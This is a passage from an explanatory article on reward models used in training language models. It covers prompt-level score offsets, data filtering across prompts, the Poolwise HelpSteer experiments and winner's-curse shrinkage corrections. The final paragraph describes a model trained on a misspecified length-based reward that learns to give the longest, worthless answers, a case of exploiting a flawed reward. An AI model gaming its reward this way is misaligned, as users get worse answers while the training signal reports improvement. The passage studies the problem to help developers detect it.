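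A reward model that orders every pair correctly can therefore be less effective for training than one that orders nearly every pair wrongly, if the second scores one excellent response far above the rest. Some of these proofs use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. Dividing rewards by each group's own spread speeds up training but also changes how prompts compare, whereas multiplying all rewards by one number would only speed up training.

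### Choosing data across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, such as by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of responses across thousands of prompts. In the earlier example, two medical answers score 5 and 3 and two poems score 2 and 1. If a developer keeps the top two responses, she keeps both medical answers. If she first subtracts each prompt's mean, the order within each prompt stays the same, but the scores become 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, so she keeps the better poem instead of the weaker medical answer.

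Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, propose a way to test reward models on this task. A developer uses the reward model to score a pool of responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, and measures their average quality using labels from another source. She reports accuracy within prompts separately.

The main test used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping a random 30% would give an average rating of 2.83, and keeping the best-rated 30% would give 3.73. Six reward models selected sets that averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

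Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other responses that two language models had written to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, but the selected sets' average ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The model with the largest drop lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. Half of its selected responses changed, and the new ones averaged 2.65, while those they replaced averaged 3.31. Subtracting the means had moved selections away from prompts whose responses were better overall.

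This is surprising because training on pairwise labels leaves the prompt offset undetermined. Three of the six reward models learned from pairwise preferences, and two of those had the largest losses. Evidently a trained network's offsets don't have to be arbitrary, perhaps because features that distinguish good responses to one prompt also distinguish prompts with good responses. But pairwise labels don't guarantee this, so a developer has to check it.

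How much the offsets help also depends on the ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings, but almost none in a later version of the dataset. On two other tasks, subtracting the means lowered compliance with instructions for all six models and the content coverage of summaries for five of the six.

A second experiment trained the offsets deliberately. When a reward model learns from ratings by minimizing squared error, the loss for each prompt splits into two parts:

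- the error in the differences between responses to that prompt
- the squared error in the prompt's mean score.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version with both parts, one with the means shuffled between prompts, and one without the second part. They trained each version in two sizes, with five random seeds.

The larger models without the second part had the best accuracy within prompts, at 76.1% compared with 75.3% for the models with correct means. But when each kept its top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts, the models with correct means kept responses rated 0.118 points higher on average (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). The smaller models showed the same pattern. A developer who used the small difference in accuracy to choose between these models would choose the wrong one for filtering data.

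It is less clear whether better selection leads to a better chatbot. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned one model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered after subtracting the means, and two AI judges preferred neither. The judges' verdicts often changed with the order of the two answers, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

A fixed cutoff is even riskier than a fixed share, because doubling the scores would also change which responses are selected. For five of the six reward models, a cutoff that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept between 46% and 60% on the later version.

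### The highest of many noisy scores

Even if scores are right on average, the highest is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth 0. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85. The table gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values, using a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation.

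| Gap between neighboring true values | Average overstatement of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

More candidates make the overstatement worse. With 10 equally good responses, the highest score averages 1.54, and with 500 it averages 3.04.

A developer can correct this with shrinkage, which pulls each score toward the average. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts automatically, multiplies each score's distance from the average by

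*b* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and *s* that of the error. This is the same fraction as the reliability of a single rating. Suppose true quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, so *b* is 0.5. The highest of 10 scores is then 2.18 above the average, but the true value of that response is only 1.09 above it. Halving the score gives the right value on average.

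If every score is equally noisy, correcting for the noise doesn't change which response wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) also distinguishes estimating a winner's value from choosing the right winner. The corrected value still matters when a developer is deciding whether an apparent improvement is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. Such a change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the average measured gain in those cases is 0.53 points, although the true effect is still a loss of 1 point.

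Shrinkage can change which response ranks highest when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Response A scores 3 with a standard error of 2, and response B scores 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. Then *b* is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Multiplying each score by its *b* gives corrected scores of 0.6 and 1.2, so B is the better choice. A developer who filters data across prompts without estimating each score's error will keep too many responses from the prompts with the least reliable scores.

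The correction depends on its assumptions. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that methods of this kind are sensitive to the assumed spread of true values. Shrinkage also assumes that errors are random, but a reward model may consistently overrate the same kind of response.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example that can be restated in terms of answer length. Suppose answers get steadily better up to 90% of the maximum length, then quickly get worse and are worth nothing at the maximum. A straight line fitted to answers of all lengths predicts that the longest answer will have 95% of the best possible value. Training a model with that line as its reward would produce the longest answers, which are worthless. Testing the line on a fresh sample of the same kind would reveal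 little of the error, because the line fits well at most lengths. The developer would find the error by asking people to rate the trained model's answers.
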